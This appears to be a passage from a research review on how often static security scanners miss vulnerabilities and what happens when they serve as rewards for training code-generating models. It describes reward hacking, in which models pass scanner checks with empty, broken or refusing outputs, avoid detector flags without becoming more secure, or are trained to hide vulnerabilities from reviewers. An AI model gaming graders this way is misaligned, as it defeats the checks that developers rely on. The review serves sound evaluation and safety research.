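The ranking of scanners can reverse between synthetic and real code. Li and colleagues also ran their seven scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, which consists of 2,740 small Java test cases. Contrast came first with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of vulnerabilities found) of 84.4%, but it found only one of the 165 real flaws. Horusec scored 29.7% on the synthetic cases but did best on the real ones. Semgrep scored 79.8% on the benchmark and found about 5% of the real flaws.

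Two examples from the same study show what makes real code harder for scanners. Both are path traversal flaws, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. In the synthetic example, the program reads a file name from a cookie and opens that file a few lines later. In the real one, a method cleans the path inadequately and stores it in an object, and a different method reads it from there. To catch this flaw, a scanner has to connect the two methods and recognize that the cleaning is inadequate.

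How a detection is defined matters about as much. Of Li and colleagues' 165 flaws, Semgrep raised some alert in a vulnerable file for 60, raised one in a vulnerable method for 37, and correctly named the weakness there for 9. The same scan therefore has a miss rate of 64% if any alert in a vulnerable file counts as a detection, or 95% if the alert must be in a vulnerable method and name the right weakness.

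A grader that rejects code with any alert works like the loosest of these definitions, because it doesn't check whether the alert is about the real flaw. Detection rates under that definition are therefore better for estimating how much vulnerable code would lose marks. However, they are a poor guide to what a model would learn, because if the alert is about something else, the model can remove the cause of the alert, keep the vulnerability and get full marks.

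The share of flaws that scanners miss also depends heavily on the mix of weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' collection, 38 of the 165 flaws come from a single Java library, jackson-databind, and the scanners found none of them. Without that library, the share that all seven missed would fall from 71% to 62%. By contrast, the scanners together found all four of the high-severity injection flaws. In Lipp and colleagues' study, the six scanners did worst on flaws in control flow and input handling, finding 2 of 19 when the alert had to name the right class. NIST (2023) also found, in its *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI Report* on an exercise that ran from 2018 to 2023, that the tools' effectiveness depended heavily on the test cases and on the class and complexity of the bugs.

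Few of the misses were due to a lack of rules. Li and colleagues judged that only 3 of the 117 flaws no scanner had found had no relevant rule in any tool. Another 24 were hard for static analysis in general, such as flaws that let an attacker exhaust a program's memory or other resources. For the other 90, at least one scanner had a relevant rule, but the rule was too weak. For example, CodeQL's default rule for path traversal treated input as safe after any check, even an inadequate one.

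Better rules should therefore help, and many users never change the default ones. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) measured detection rates of 11.2% to 26.5% for individual scanners before extending Semgrep's rules, according to Tang and colleagues. Lipp and colleagues switched on every relevant check, including those that were off by default, so cautious settings don't fully explain their miss rates. Broad rules can also produce misleading results. In Tang and colleagues' test, one generic Semgrep rule produced 63% of all the alerts that counted, and it flagged both vulnerable and fixed code.

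Updating a scanner can also make it miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, whose work Tang and colleagues summarize, ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities and found 21 that CodeQL stopped detecting after a version change.

Finally, scanners miss some vulnerabilities because the scan fails. Semgrep reported success on every one of Tang and colleagues' snapshots, but the logs for 79% of them contained parsing errors or timeouts, and in 109 cases it had not scanned any file. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL on one group of programs for more than two weeks without getting a result, and counted all 59 vulnerabilities in those programs as missed. A grader that treats failed scans as clean would reward code for being hard to scan.

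### What more scanners add

Li and colleagues' data provide a test of the independence assumption from the previous section. If their seven scanners missed vulnerabilities independently, their combined miss rate would be 63%. It was actually 71%, so the scanners tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. They still complement each other, since the best single scanner missed 87%.

Adding scanners helps less as the set grows. In Esposito and colleagues' comparison, the best single scanner found 12 types of weakness, the best pair 24, the best three 30 and the best four 35. Six scanners reached the final total of 38, and the remaining two added nothing. Most of the types found were detected by only one scanner, so a developer's choice of scanners matters more than the number.

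A scanner can be worth adding even if it does badly alone. Infer and CodeChecker found relatively few of the vulnerabilities in Lipp and colleagues' study, but they appear in many of the best combinations because they caught flaws that the others missed. The best combinations of free scanners also found at least as many vulnerabilities as the commercial scanner. Combining scanners lowered the miss rate by 11 to 17 percentage points compared with the best scanner alone. (The paper's summary gives 21 to 34 points, but those are the numbers of additional vulnerabilities found.) However, the combination also flagged about 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions, nearly all of which had no known vulnerability.

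### False alarms and the misses they encourage

Scanners have a reputation for false alarms, and results from real projects support it. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, ran CodeQL on 120 Java projects and found that 95.7% of its 865 alerts were false. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) found only 45 real bugs among 364 warnings from CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck about memory errors in the Linux kernel and two other large projects.

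This is compatible with the high precision that Esposito and colleagues measured, because precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If a share $v$ of functions is vulnerable, and a scanner flags a share $r$ of the vulnerable functions and $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{v\,r}{v\,r + (1-v)\,f}$$

A scanner that flags half of all vulnerable functions and 1% of safe ones would have a precision of 96% on Juliet, where about 34% of the methods are vulnerable for a typical weakness that the scanners can find. In the programs that Lipp and colleagues used, known vulnerabilities affected 223 of 55,203 functions, or 0.4%. The same scanner's precision there would be 17%, so a developer would look at about five false alarms for each real flaw.

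*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers and found that false positives were the most common complaint. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned them as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poorly presented output. The review counted papers, so it doesn't show how many developers feel this way or how strongly.

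Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024), as Tang and colleagues report, asked practitioners directly, however, and found that they fear false negatives most but rarely benchmark their tools. A developer sees every false alarm and loses time on it, but doesn't see a missed flaw until somebody finds it another way. A company that sells or maintains a scanner will therefore hear much more about false alarms, which gives it a reason to withhold uncertain alerts, as the makers of RacerD and SonarQube chose to do.

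Users also cause misses when they tell a scanner to ignore certain warnings. According to *Sifting the Noise* (2026), 50.8% of these instructions no longer suppress anything because the code has changed, but they may hide a real vulnerability later.

A language model can sometimes reduce false alarms with a smaller loss of real detections. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used a language model to review each of Semgrep's alerts on the OWASP Benchmark. False positives fell from 560 to 64, while the share of vulnerabilities found fell by only 3.1%. This is a good tradeoff on synthetic code with accidental flaws, but it could be a worse one against an attacker, who can look for vulnerabilities that the model wrongly dismisses.

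Vulnerable code can be much more common during training than in finished software, as it was among the working programs in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. By the formula above, even a fairly noisy scanner then has high precision, so a developer could turn on rules that would raise too many false alarms in daily work.

### Flaws that nobody tried to hide

All these vulnerabilities were either accidents or examples written for testing, and none was written to evade a scanner. The studies therefore measure how well scanners detect ordinary mistakes, which helps judge how well a grader would work without an attacker.

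Even for that purpose, real CVEs are a biased sample. Lipp and colleagues cite a study of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one static analyzer. A flaw that a scanner catches before release usually doesn't get a CVE, so the list contains a disproportionate number of flaws that scanners missed. This probably makes miss rates look higher than they would be on freshly written code. However, the list also leaves out undiscovered vulnerabilities, and scanners may do worse on those. The main studies cover only Java, C and C++, mostly in large projects, so their rates may not apply to short Python functions like the order lookup.

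An attacker could pick flaws at random from a list like Lipp and colleagues' and scan them, unmodified, until one gets through. The best combination of scanners missed 30% of flaws under the loosest definition of detection, so the attacker would need about 3.3 tries on average to find one that raises no alert in the affected functions. The three hypothetical independent scanners in the previous section required 16. This works only if the attacker will accept any flaw that gets through. An attacker who wants a particular flaw that scanners catch well, such as a simple SQL injection, has to disguise it, and a benchmark of accidental flaws can't measure how often that succeeds.

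## How scanner verdicts compare with running the code and with human review

The flaws in the previous section were already known because someone had reported or planted them. A model's answer to a new task has no such record, so researchers must run the code, attack it or read it themselves to check a scanner's verdict. Their results differ widely. CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs in the largest of these studies with human labels, while a purpose-built static check missed fewer than one in twenty in an audit that used working exploits.

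### Broken code that counts as secure

Many papers on secure code generation rely on scanners alone. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed nine 2025 studies on the topic from leading software engineering venues. Eight scored the code with static analysis tools, and in four of those, nobody inspected the code by hand.

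Scanners raise no alerts on empty programs, as Yao and colleagues found during training. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes it on secure examples, and PromSec repairs the code and rewrites the prompt in a loop until a scanner finds nothing. The test tasks were in Python and had unit tests for both function and security.

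The scanners raised no alert on 54.6% to 98.5% of the outputs, depending on the method and the scanner. Tessa and colleagues then counted an output as secure only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit, the unit tests and a review by GPT-4o. They report that 7.0% to 15.5% of the outputs met this standard.

These joint figures must be too high. An output that satisfies every check must also pass the unit tests, but only 5.8% of SVEN's outputs, 3.0% of SafeCoder's and 13.3% of PromSec's did. The fall is therefore even steeper than reported. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint figures almost exactly match the share that GPT-4o alone judged secure.

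But a steep fall doesn't mean the scanners missed that many vulnerabilities. Tessa and colleagues also report how many outputs didn't run properly and how many ran but failed a test. These totals limit how many of the outputs without a CodeQL alert could belong to each group. For SVEN, 66.3% of outputs raised no alert. At most 5.8% passed the tests and at most 46.0% didn't run properly, so at least 14.5% must have raised no alert and run but failed a test. The same reasoning gives the other ranges in this table, where every figure is a share of all the outputs expected from the method.

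| Method | No CodeQL alert | Of these: broken | Of these: ran but failed a test | Of these: passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 32.9–46.0% | 14.5–27.6% | At most 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 28.4–37.0% | 24.8–33.4% | At most 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 58.5–60.0% | 25.2–26.7% | At most 13.3% |

Broken code therefore makes up between 44% and 69% of the outputs that CodeQL passed. Any vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed in working code are in the next column, but they probably account for only part of it, because a safe program also fails a test if it gives a wrong answer.

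A scanner's score can improve as the code gets worse. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the prompts, the share of PromSec's outputs that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and the share that were broken rose from 60.0% to 70.8%. The share without a CodeQL alert rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.4%.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, looked at how the code breaks. They started with 146 programs by the model DeepSeek-Coder that worked but had a scanner alert, and applied four methods to each task: the same three and CodeGuard+, which changes how the model picks its next word. In 183 cases the result was a program that no longer raised an alert and no longer worked. Dai and colleagues read all 183. In 143 of them, the method had simply removed the risky code. For example, a model that was supposed to write a function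 for creating files returned only the import lines and the function's declaration. Only 8 of the 183 still contained a vulnerability that the scanners had missed. (All these programs were broken, so this says little about how often scanners miss vulnerabilities in working code.)

Leaving out code that doesn't compile is only a partial fix. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before computing the share of programs without a CodeQL alert. In one experiment, directly editing some of a model's weights raised this share from 54.9% to 78.9% on types of weakness that the edits had not covered, but cut the model's success rate on a separate set of ordinary programming tasks from 14.0% to 2.5%. The paper also uses a joint measure that requires code to pass both the scanners and the unit tests, so code that fails the tests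 can't raise the score.

Adding unit tests to the graders gives the same protection, provided the developer combines the scores sensibly. Under the equally weighted reward from the first section, an empty function that runs but fails every test gets 0.5, because the scanner finds nothing in it. Version A, which works but is vulnerable, also gets 0.5. Training on this reward would favour version B over both, but if the model never wrote version B, training would not favour working code over an empty function.

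### What human reviewers found

Firouzi and Ghafari measured missed vulnerabilities more directly in their own experiment. They used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, ten per task. The model had also criticized and revised its code, a technique that earlier work had found to give the most secure results. Each task was designed around one type of weakness from the CWE Top 25. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.94 (corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

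The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the programs. CodeQL raised no alert on 80%, which is enough to show that it missed many of them, even without comparing the results program by program. It flagged only 20% of the programs. If every one of those alerts had been correct, CodeQL would have caught 20 of every 39 vulnerable programs, so

$$\text{false-negative rate} \ge \frac{39-20}{39} \approx 49\%$$

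Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs (its recall) and that 67% of its alerts were correct (its precision). It missed more vulnerable programs than it wrongly flagged, so the real rate of vulnerable programs was higher than the rate it reported.

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, almost exactly the 61% that the reviewers considered safe. This looks like near-perfect agreement, but Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs and only 52% of its alerts were correct. In every 1,000 programs, it would miss about 180 vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 190 safe ones, and the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total. A study that reports only the share of code a scanner passes can therefore get the right total while being wrong about more than a third of the programs. (Firouzi and Ghafari state that Semgrep was right about 65% of programs and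 CodeQL about 61%, but their recall and precision figures imply about 63% and 68%.)

Together, Semgrep and CodeQL caught 58% of the vulnerable programs and missed 42%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed only 30%. Both scanners flagged the same 30% of the programs, which was nearly everything CodeQL caught, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised the detection rate by about 4 percentage points.

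The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task was designed around, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real flaws of another type. They also judged the code only by reading it, so they may have counted weaknesses that an attacker couldn't exploit.

Dai and colleagues also checked by hand a smaller set of programs from one model, Mistral with SVEN applied. Of 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL missed 19, Bandit missed 18 and Bearer, another static analyzer, missed 12. On the 21 safe programs, CodeQL raised no false alarms, Bandit raised 2 and Bearer raised 6. These are too few programs to give reliable rates, but CodeQL's many misses are consistent with its results on Dai and colleagues' two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each, where it passed nearly 100% of the code from every model while Bearer and Bandit passed far less.

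As with the order lookup, many of these tasks ask for a single function with no obvious source. One of Dai and colleagues' examples is a function that runs a shell script whose name it receives as an argument. They count this as a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. But the task was to run the script provided, so the danger depends on who can choose the script, which the function alone doesn't show. Some disagreements between scanners and reviewers probably come from different assumptions about the missing parts of the program.

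Dai and colleagues tested two language models as judges on the same 42 programs. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also 18 of the 21 safe ones. Llama3.3-70B flagged all 42. Qwen2.5 flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, although the program had no logging. These false alarms are another reason to distrust Tessa and colleagues' joint figures. Their judge, GPT-4o, flagged between 63% and 79% of the outputs. GPT-4o may be more accurate than the other two models, but a high rate of alerts from a language model is weak evidence that the scanners missed real flaws.

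### Attacking code that the scanners passed

Running an attack against the code can settle whether a flaw is exploitable. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security collections. Only some of the files are described as model-written; others are benchmark programs and deliberately risky code. Both scanners passed 654 of the files, and at least one flagged each of the other 701.

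An agent built on the small model GPT-5.4-nano then read these 654 files and listed 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 of them. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment, making five separate attempts at each suspected weakness. Pourleyli and colleagues counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three attempts succeeded. They confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, 12.7% of those that had passed both scanners. Including partial successes raises the count to 95 files, or 14.5%.

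This figure is the share of clean results that were wrong, not the false-negative rate. Nobody tested how many of the 701 flagged files were really vulnerable, but the false-negative rate was at least 10.6%. That is the rate if all 701 were vulnerable, since the scanners would then have missed 83 of 784 vulnerable files. The rate was higher if fewer of the flagged files were vulnerable, or if there were exploitable weaknesses that the first agent didn't suspect.

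That limit depends on the confirmations being correct, and some of them are doubtful. All 29 suspected cases in two categories of weak random numbers were confirmed, but Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that an "attack" in these categories often shows only that the program uses an ordinary random number generator, which both agents would recognize from the same clues. The largest group of confirmations, 27 of 120, concerned programs that use too much memory or computing time. Many of these flaws are easy to demonstrate but do little damage in practice. None of the suspected code injections, which would usually be much more serious, was confirmed.

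The results also depend heavily on one collection, RedCode, which was built to test risky behaviour by coding agents and supplied 88% of the confirmations. In SecurityEval, the collection closest to ordinary programming requests, the agents confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The 12.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate for everyday code from a coding assistant.

The study is more convincing about which flaws scanners miss. Bandit and Semgrep raised no alerts in any of the 1,355 files for several categories of flaw that the agents later confirmed, including weak password hashing (9 confirmed cases) and missing authorization (6). The scanners also missed flaws in categories they do cover. Bandit found path traversal in some files, but the agents confirmed 7 more cases in files that had passed.

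This kind of testing is slow. The two scanners took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 files, while the agents took almost 29 hours to test the 654 clean ones, although they spent much of that time repeating every step five times.

### A static check that missed few exploits

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for static analysis. Pahwa and colleagues trained one group of models to hide vulnerabilities in changes to real web applications and another group to find them. For each change, the training system builds the application, runs its tests and then attacks the running program. Pahwa and colleagues compared the results of these attacks with those of a static check on 600 changes.

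| | Exploit worked | No exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Static check flagged the change | 390 | 35 |
| Static check did not flag it | 19 | 156 |

The static check missed 19 of the 409 changes with a working exploit, or 4.6%. It flagged 35 of the 191 changes without one, or 18.3%. The two methods agreed on 91% of the changes, with a kappa of 0.79.

Much of this success comes from how closely the check fits the test. Every vulnerability belongs to a known type, and the training system already has a working attack for that type. The check also compares the program with and without the change, so it counts only weaknesses that the change introduced. In Tang and colleagues' snapshots, old alerts elsewhere in the file did count, which made CodeQL flag vulnerable and fixed code about equally often.

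The places chosen for the vulnerabilities also suited the static check. Pahwa and colleagues found many of them by searching the code for the same list of dangerous calls that the check uses. In the application used for their main experiments, searching for these calls alone would have found 38 of the 60 places. Most of the others came from earlier attacks or from a language model that read the code and also looked for weaknesses that involve no dangerous call, such as a missing permission check.

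Finally, training rewarded the models that wrote the changes when an exploit worked and the reviewing models failed to spot it, but not for evading the static check. Pahwa and colleagues deliberately kept the static result out of the reward so that neither set of models could learn to fit the analyzer.

The exploit test is also imperfect, because each attack covers only one type of weakness. Some of the 35 apparent false alarms may be real flaws that the attack failed to trigger, which would make the static check better than it looks. Some of the 156 changes that passed both checks may also contain flaws that neither could find, which would make it worse.

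A developer could build a similar grader for training tasks designed around a known weakness, because they would know what to look for and where. This is much harder for tasks collected from public repositories. The grader also wouldn't cover attacks that use a different type of weakness.

### What could reconcile the results

The next table puts the results on the same scale. The gap between the first two percentage columns matters most for a grader. The figures for Firouzi and Ghafari are calculated from their recall and precision.

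| Study | Check | Vulnerable code that passed | Safe code that passed | Clean results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 66% | 89% | 32% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 46% | 68% | 30% |
| Dai and colleagues | CodeQL | 90% | 100% | 48% |
| Dai and colleagues | Bearer | 57% | 71% | 44% |
| Dai and colleagues | Bandit | 86% | 90% | 49% |
| Pourleyli and colleagues | Bandit and Semgrep | Unknown | Unknown | 13%, if the confirmations are correct |
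| Pahwa and colleagues | Matched static check | 5% | 82% | 11% |

The share of clean results that are wrong, shown in the last column, depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. Pahwa and colleagues' check does only slightly better on this measure than the scanners Pourleyli and colleagues used, but exploits worked on 68% of Pahwa and colleagues' changes. If only 39% had been vulnerable, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, the same check would have been wrong in 3.5% of its clean results, compared with 32% for CodeQL.

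The studies also define vulnerabilities differently. Reviewers can count a weakness that no attack would trigger, which makes a scanner's miss rate look worse, but this can't plausibly explain the difference. CodeQL missed about 278 of the roughly 421 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers had labelled vulnerable. For its true miss rate to be 4.6%, about 271 of those 278 labels would have to be wrong, and all the labels on the programs it caught would have to be right.

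A more likely explanation is that the checks had different tasks. A general scanner has to look for many types of weakness without other information about the code. Pahwa and colleagues' check looked for a few known types in complete applications, where untrusted input enters through a real web request. Firouzi and Ghafari's programs were short answers to separate prompts and may have lacked the sources of untrusted input that CodeQL needs.

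Researchers could test this by running CodeQL and Semgrep, with their default rules, on the 600 changes. If the scanners missed most of the 409 exploits, the advantage would come from matching the check to the weakness. If they caught nearly all of the exploits, the advantage would come from testing complete applications, and developers could make ordinary scanners better graders by setting tasks in whole projects. Running attacks on Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs would show how many of the missed weaknesses an attacker could use.

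Neither test would show how reliable the check remains once it is part of the reward, when training can reinforce vulnerable rollouts that pass it. Even with a miss rate of 4.6%, at least one of eight vulnerable rollouts would pass about 32% of the time, if misses are independent.

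## Training experiments with scanners in the reward

A grader that misses vulnerabilities can still improve a model, as long as safe code scores higher than vulnerable code on average. Several research groups have tested this by putting a scanner, or a model trained to do a scanner's job, into the reward. The trained models wrote code that raised far fewer alerts. It is less clear whether that code is harder to attack, because most evaluations also relied on scanners.

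### Why tests alone can make security worse

The best evidence for scanner graders comes from REAL, the training method of Yao and colleagues. Its detector covers 18 CWEs. Before tracing sources to sinks, it rewrites a program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes it easier to see where a value came from. The detector accounts for statement order but doesn't distinguish between calls to the same function. Yao and colleagues found this sufficient for short, self-contained programs.

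One of their experiments used SafeSQL, a set of database tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote by elaborating on seed programs. It has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks. They trained copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, each with one of three rewards: unit tests only, the detector only, or the combined reward from the first section, with equal weights. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version (7B).

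| Reward | Passed the tests | Passed the detector | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at writing working queries, but it cut the share of programs that passed the detector from 88% to 6%. Only 3 of the 85 programs passed both checks, down from 50 before training. With the combined reward, 73 passed both. Adding the detector reduced the amount of working code only slightly, from 74 tasks to 73.

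The fall to 6% is surprising, because tests like those for the order lookup give versions A and B the same score. One possible explanation is that joined strings passed slightly more often early in training, perhaps because they make queries with several conditions easier to assemble. Reinforcement learning can make a slightly favored pattern dominant if nothing in the reward counteracts it. The smaller versions of the model fell similarly, from 54% to 5% with 0.5 billion parameters and from 46% to 8% with 3 billion. On SecCodePLT+, a broader set of security tasks, the 7B model fell only from 39% to 35%, so the SQL result is probably an extreme case.

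Scanners are also more practical than exploit tests, because the same rules apply to every task, while somebody has to write an exploit test for each task. Masud and colleagues note in their survey that reliable results from running code are often unavailable for vulnerability detection and repair. SafeSQL and SecCodePLT+ come with safety tests, so Yao and colleagues could compare the two kinds of reward directly. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model trained with the detector passed both checks on 62% of tasks, compared with 32% for the one trained with safety tests.

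### When the same detector trains and scores the model

That last comparison favours REAL, because "passing both checks" includes passing the detector used in its reward, while the model trained on safety tests never received feedback from that detector. A fairer comparison would score both models with the detector and the safety tests. The functional tests favour neither model, and the model trained with the detector did better on those too, passing 76% against 63%.

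The 100% on SafeSQL has the same problem. A model could get that score by learning to write safe queries or by learning to write unsafe ones in a form the detector misses. An example from the paper supports the first explanation. Early in training, the 0.5B model built its query by joining strings and used AND where the task called for OR. Later it switched to placeholders but still had the logic wrong. By the end it had fixed the logic and also converted the price limits to numbers before using them. Placeholders are a real fix for SQL injection, so at least this program had become safer.

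The results on SecCodePLT+ are harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the dataset's own safe solutions. The fine-tuned model passed the functional tests on 87% of tasks but passed the detector on only 51%, compared with 83% for REAL. Perhaps imitation taught the model to solve the tasks but not to write safe code. But the detector is designed to flag code when in doubt, so it may be flagging code that closely resembles the safe solutions. In that case, some of REAL's lead comes from learning to avoid the detector's flags rather than from better security. Running the detector on the safe solutions themselves would help distinguish the two explanations.

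### A commercial analyzer at scale

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used an existing scanner, Amazon's CodeGuru, as the grader in *PurpCode*. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, and they counted alerts of medium severity or higher. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about security rules, a stage they call rule learning. They then ran GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, of which 78,000 concerned secure code, 46,000 were ordinary programming tasks, and the rest covered security knowledge and requests for help with cyberattacks.

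CodeGuru takes a long time to start, so running it separately for every rollout slowed training unacceptably. Liu and colleagues instead packed many rollouts into one scan, as if they were files in the same repository, and balanced the batches by lines of code. CodeGuru could then check thousands of programs in less than a minute. This largely answers the objection that scanners are too slow for a training loop, at least for short Python programs.

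The next table shows the percentage of a 14B model's answers that each benchmark counted as secure. CodeLMSec consists of prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code. CWEval also runs tests and counts an answer only if it both works and is secure.

| Benchmark | How it checks security | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval coding tasks | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
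| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval (Python) | Running tests, plus CodeQL | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The rise on CodeLMSec is impressive partly because that benchmark uses CodeQL, while the reward used CodeGuru. If the model had only learned to avoid CodeGuru's rules, CodeQL should still have flagged much of its code. But scores on CWEval barely changed, and the reinforcement learning stage, which produced most of the gain on CodeLMSec, did not improve them.

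This result does not show that the gain in security was an illusion, because CWEval could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 or 15 points. Its Python scores move in steps of 4 points, which implies about 25 tasks. With so few tasks, a score of 52% has a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. Even a change in how the training system selected prompts moved the score from 52% to 48%, a difference of one task.

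It is much less likely to have missed an improvement of nearly 60 points, but the two benchmarks might differ for other reasons. A score that requires working code can't exceed the share of code that works. If the model's programs worked on only 14 of the 25 tasks, it would score at most 56%, even if all of them were secure. The CodeLMSec prompts are also chosen to bring out vulnerabilities, which leaves more room for improvement.

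The results for SafeCoder, one of the methods that Tessa and colleagues tested, show how misleading CodeLMSec can be. When Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder to the same 14B model, the model scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, almost as high as PurpCode, but only 20% on CWEval. It also answered just 23% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. Much of its apparent security therefore came from not answering. Refusals don't explain PurpCode's score, since the final PurpCode model gave answers that CodeGuru passed for 97% of 589 harmless coding requests. But nobody ran that code, so some of it may not have worked.

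Training with CodeGuru greatly reduced the number of alerts, including alerts from a different scanner, but there is no good evidence of how much it reduced the number of exploitable flaws.

### Training on the flaws that the scanner can find

Liu and colleagues also used CodeGuru to choose their training material. They collected 8,005 pieces of Python code that predated fixes for vulnerabilities listed in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in 1,934 of them, or 24%.

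CodeGuru's true miss rate could be higher or lower than the 76% this suggests. A security fix often changes several parts of a program, so some of the collected pieces may not contain the flaw. Others may be too short to show where the dangerous input comes from. Both problems would make CodeGuru look worse than it is. But an alert on vulnerable code may concern something other than the flaw, as it often did in Tang and colleagues' snapshots, and this would make CodeGuru look better than it is.

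Liu and colleagues built their security prompts only from confirmed code, leaving out the other 6,071 pieces. This exclusion matters more for training, because the model mostly practised on tasks that tend to bring out flaws CodeGuru can find. The choice is sensible, since a grader that never raises an alert on a task gives no useful signal, but it means the training tasks tend not to cover the flaws CodeGuru misses.

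Not all of the confirmed flaws were serious, either. Resource leaks, such as files left open after an error, were among the most common. Leaks can matter for security, but if a model learned mainly to close files, its code would trigger fewer alerts without being much harder to attack.

*Lightweight Yet Secure (2026)*, which trained small models to repair scripts in Microsoft's PowerShell language, has a more extreme version of this problem. It counts a script as secure if the scanner PSScriptAnalyzer reports no warnings or errors, and one of the scanner's rules requires singular nouns in command names.

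### Results from running the code

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested a reward like REAL's on a larger set of tasks. Kadam used GRPO to train two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, rewarding code that passed the tests and raised no alerts. Kadam compared them with a much simpler use of the same tools, which takes four answers from the untrained model, discards any that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of alerts. Kadam also took four answers from each trained model and selected among them in the same way.

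Training reduced the number of alerts further, but on CWEval and BaxBench neither trained model differed from the untrained one by more than the margin of error. That margin was 7 to 8 points on CWEval, which has 119 tasks across all its languages, and about 4 points on BaxBench, which attacks complete web back ends. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they make a large one unlikely for these models.

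Using scanners and public tests to choose the best of four answers still raised the BaxBench score by about 7 points over a single answer on the three open models that Kadam tested. Some of that gain probably came from the tests, because BaxBench also requires the code to work. The result suggests that a developer should compare any scanner-trained model with one that wasn't trained with the scanner but whose answers are selected using it.

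Kadam also used one of the Gemma models to compare 66 published methods for improving code. The security methods lowered the number of alerts far more often than they raised the share of code that both worked and was secure.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, found a similar gap with PPO, the update rule that REAL also uses. PPO raised a 7B model's CodeLMSec score from 75.9% to 84.5%. The model's CWEval score rose only from 45.0% to 45.8% in Python and fell from 28.9% to 26.9% in C and C++.

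Their own method did better. A second language model marks the parts of each program that make it secure, and training gives extra reward for exactly those tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time). The idea is that security often depends on a few tokens, such as the placeholder in version B, while a single score for the whole program spreads the credit over every line. This raised the CWEval score to 54.2% in Python and 38.5% in C and C++. These test sets are also small, but the scores rose on both. The method used a language model as the grader and additional training data, so the improvement is weak evidence on whether a scanner could do the same.

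### A linter penalty and a learned grader

Bandit flagged none of the programs in Sijwali and Saha's evaluation of SecureCodeRL, so every program received the full security credit of 0.4. The average reward was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version of the model, so nearly all of it came from security. Almost none of the code solved its puzzle, and the best version passed at least one test on only 1 of 20 prompts.

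To help the model learn from its failures, Sijwali and Saha gave partial credit for code that didn't solve the task. A program that runs and prints anything at all gets 0.6 for function, even if it fails every test. If Bandit finds nothing, its total reward is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.76$$

A program that passes every test but receives the lowest security score gets a reward of only 0.6. The reward can therefore rank a harmless program that does nothing useful above a working one with a serious alert. That ranking may be right for released software, but in training it lets the model easily get most of the reward by writing harmless programs that do nothing useful.

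Their survey of three larger models also shows that code without security findings may not work. StarCoder2 had the highest share of programs without findings, 99.7%, but only 20% of its programs were valid Python. DeepSeek-Coder had the lowest share, 96.3%, and solved by far the most puzzles.

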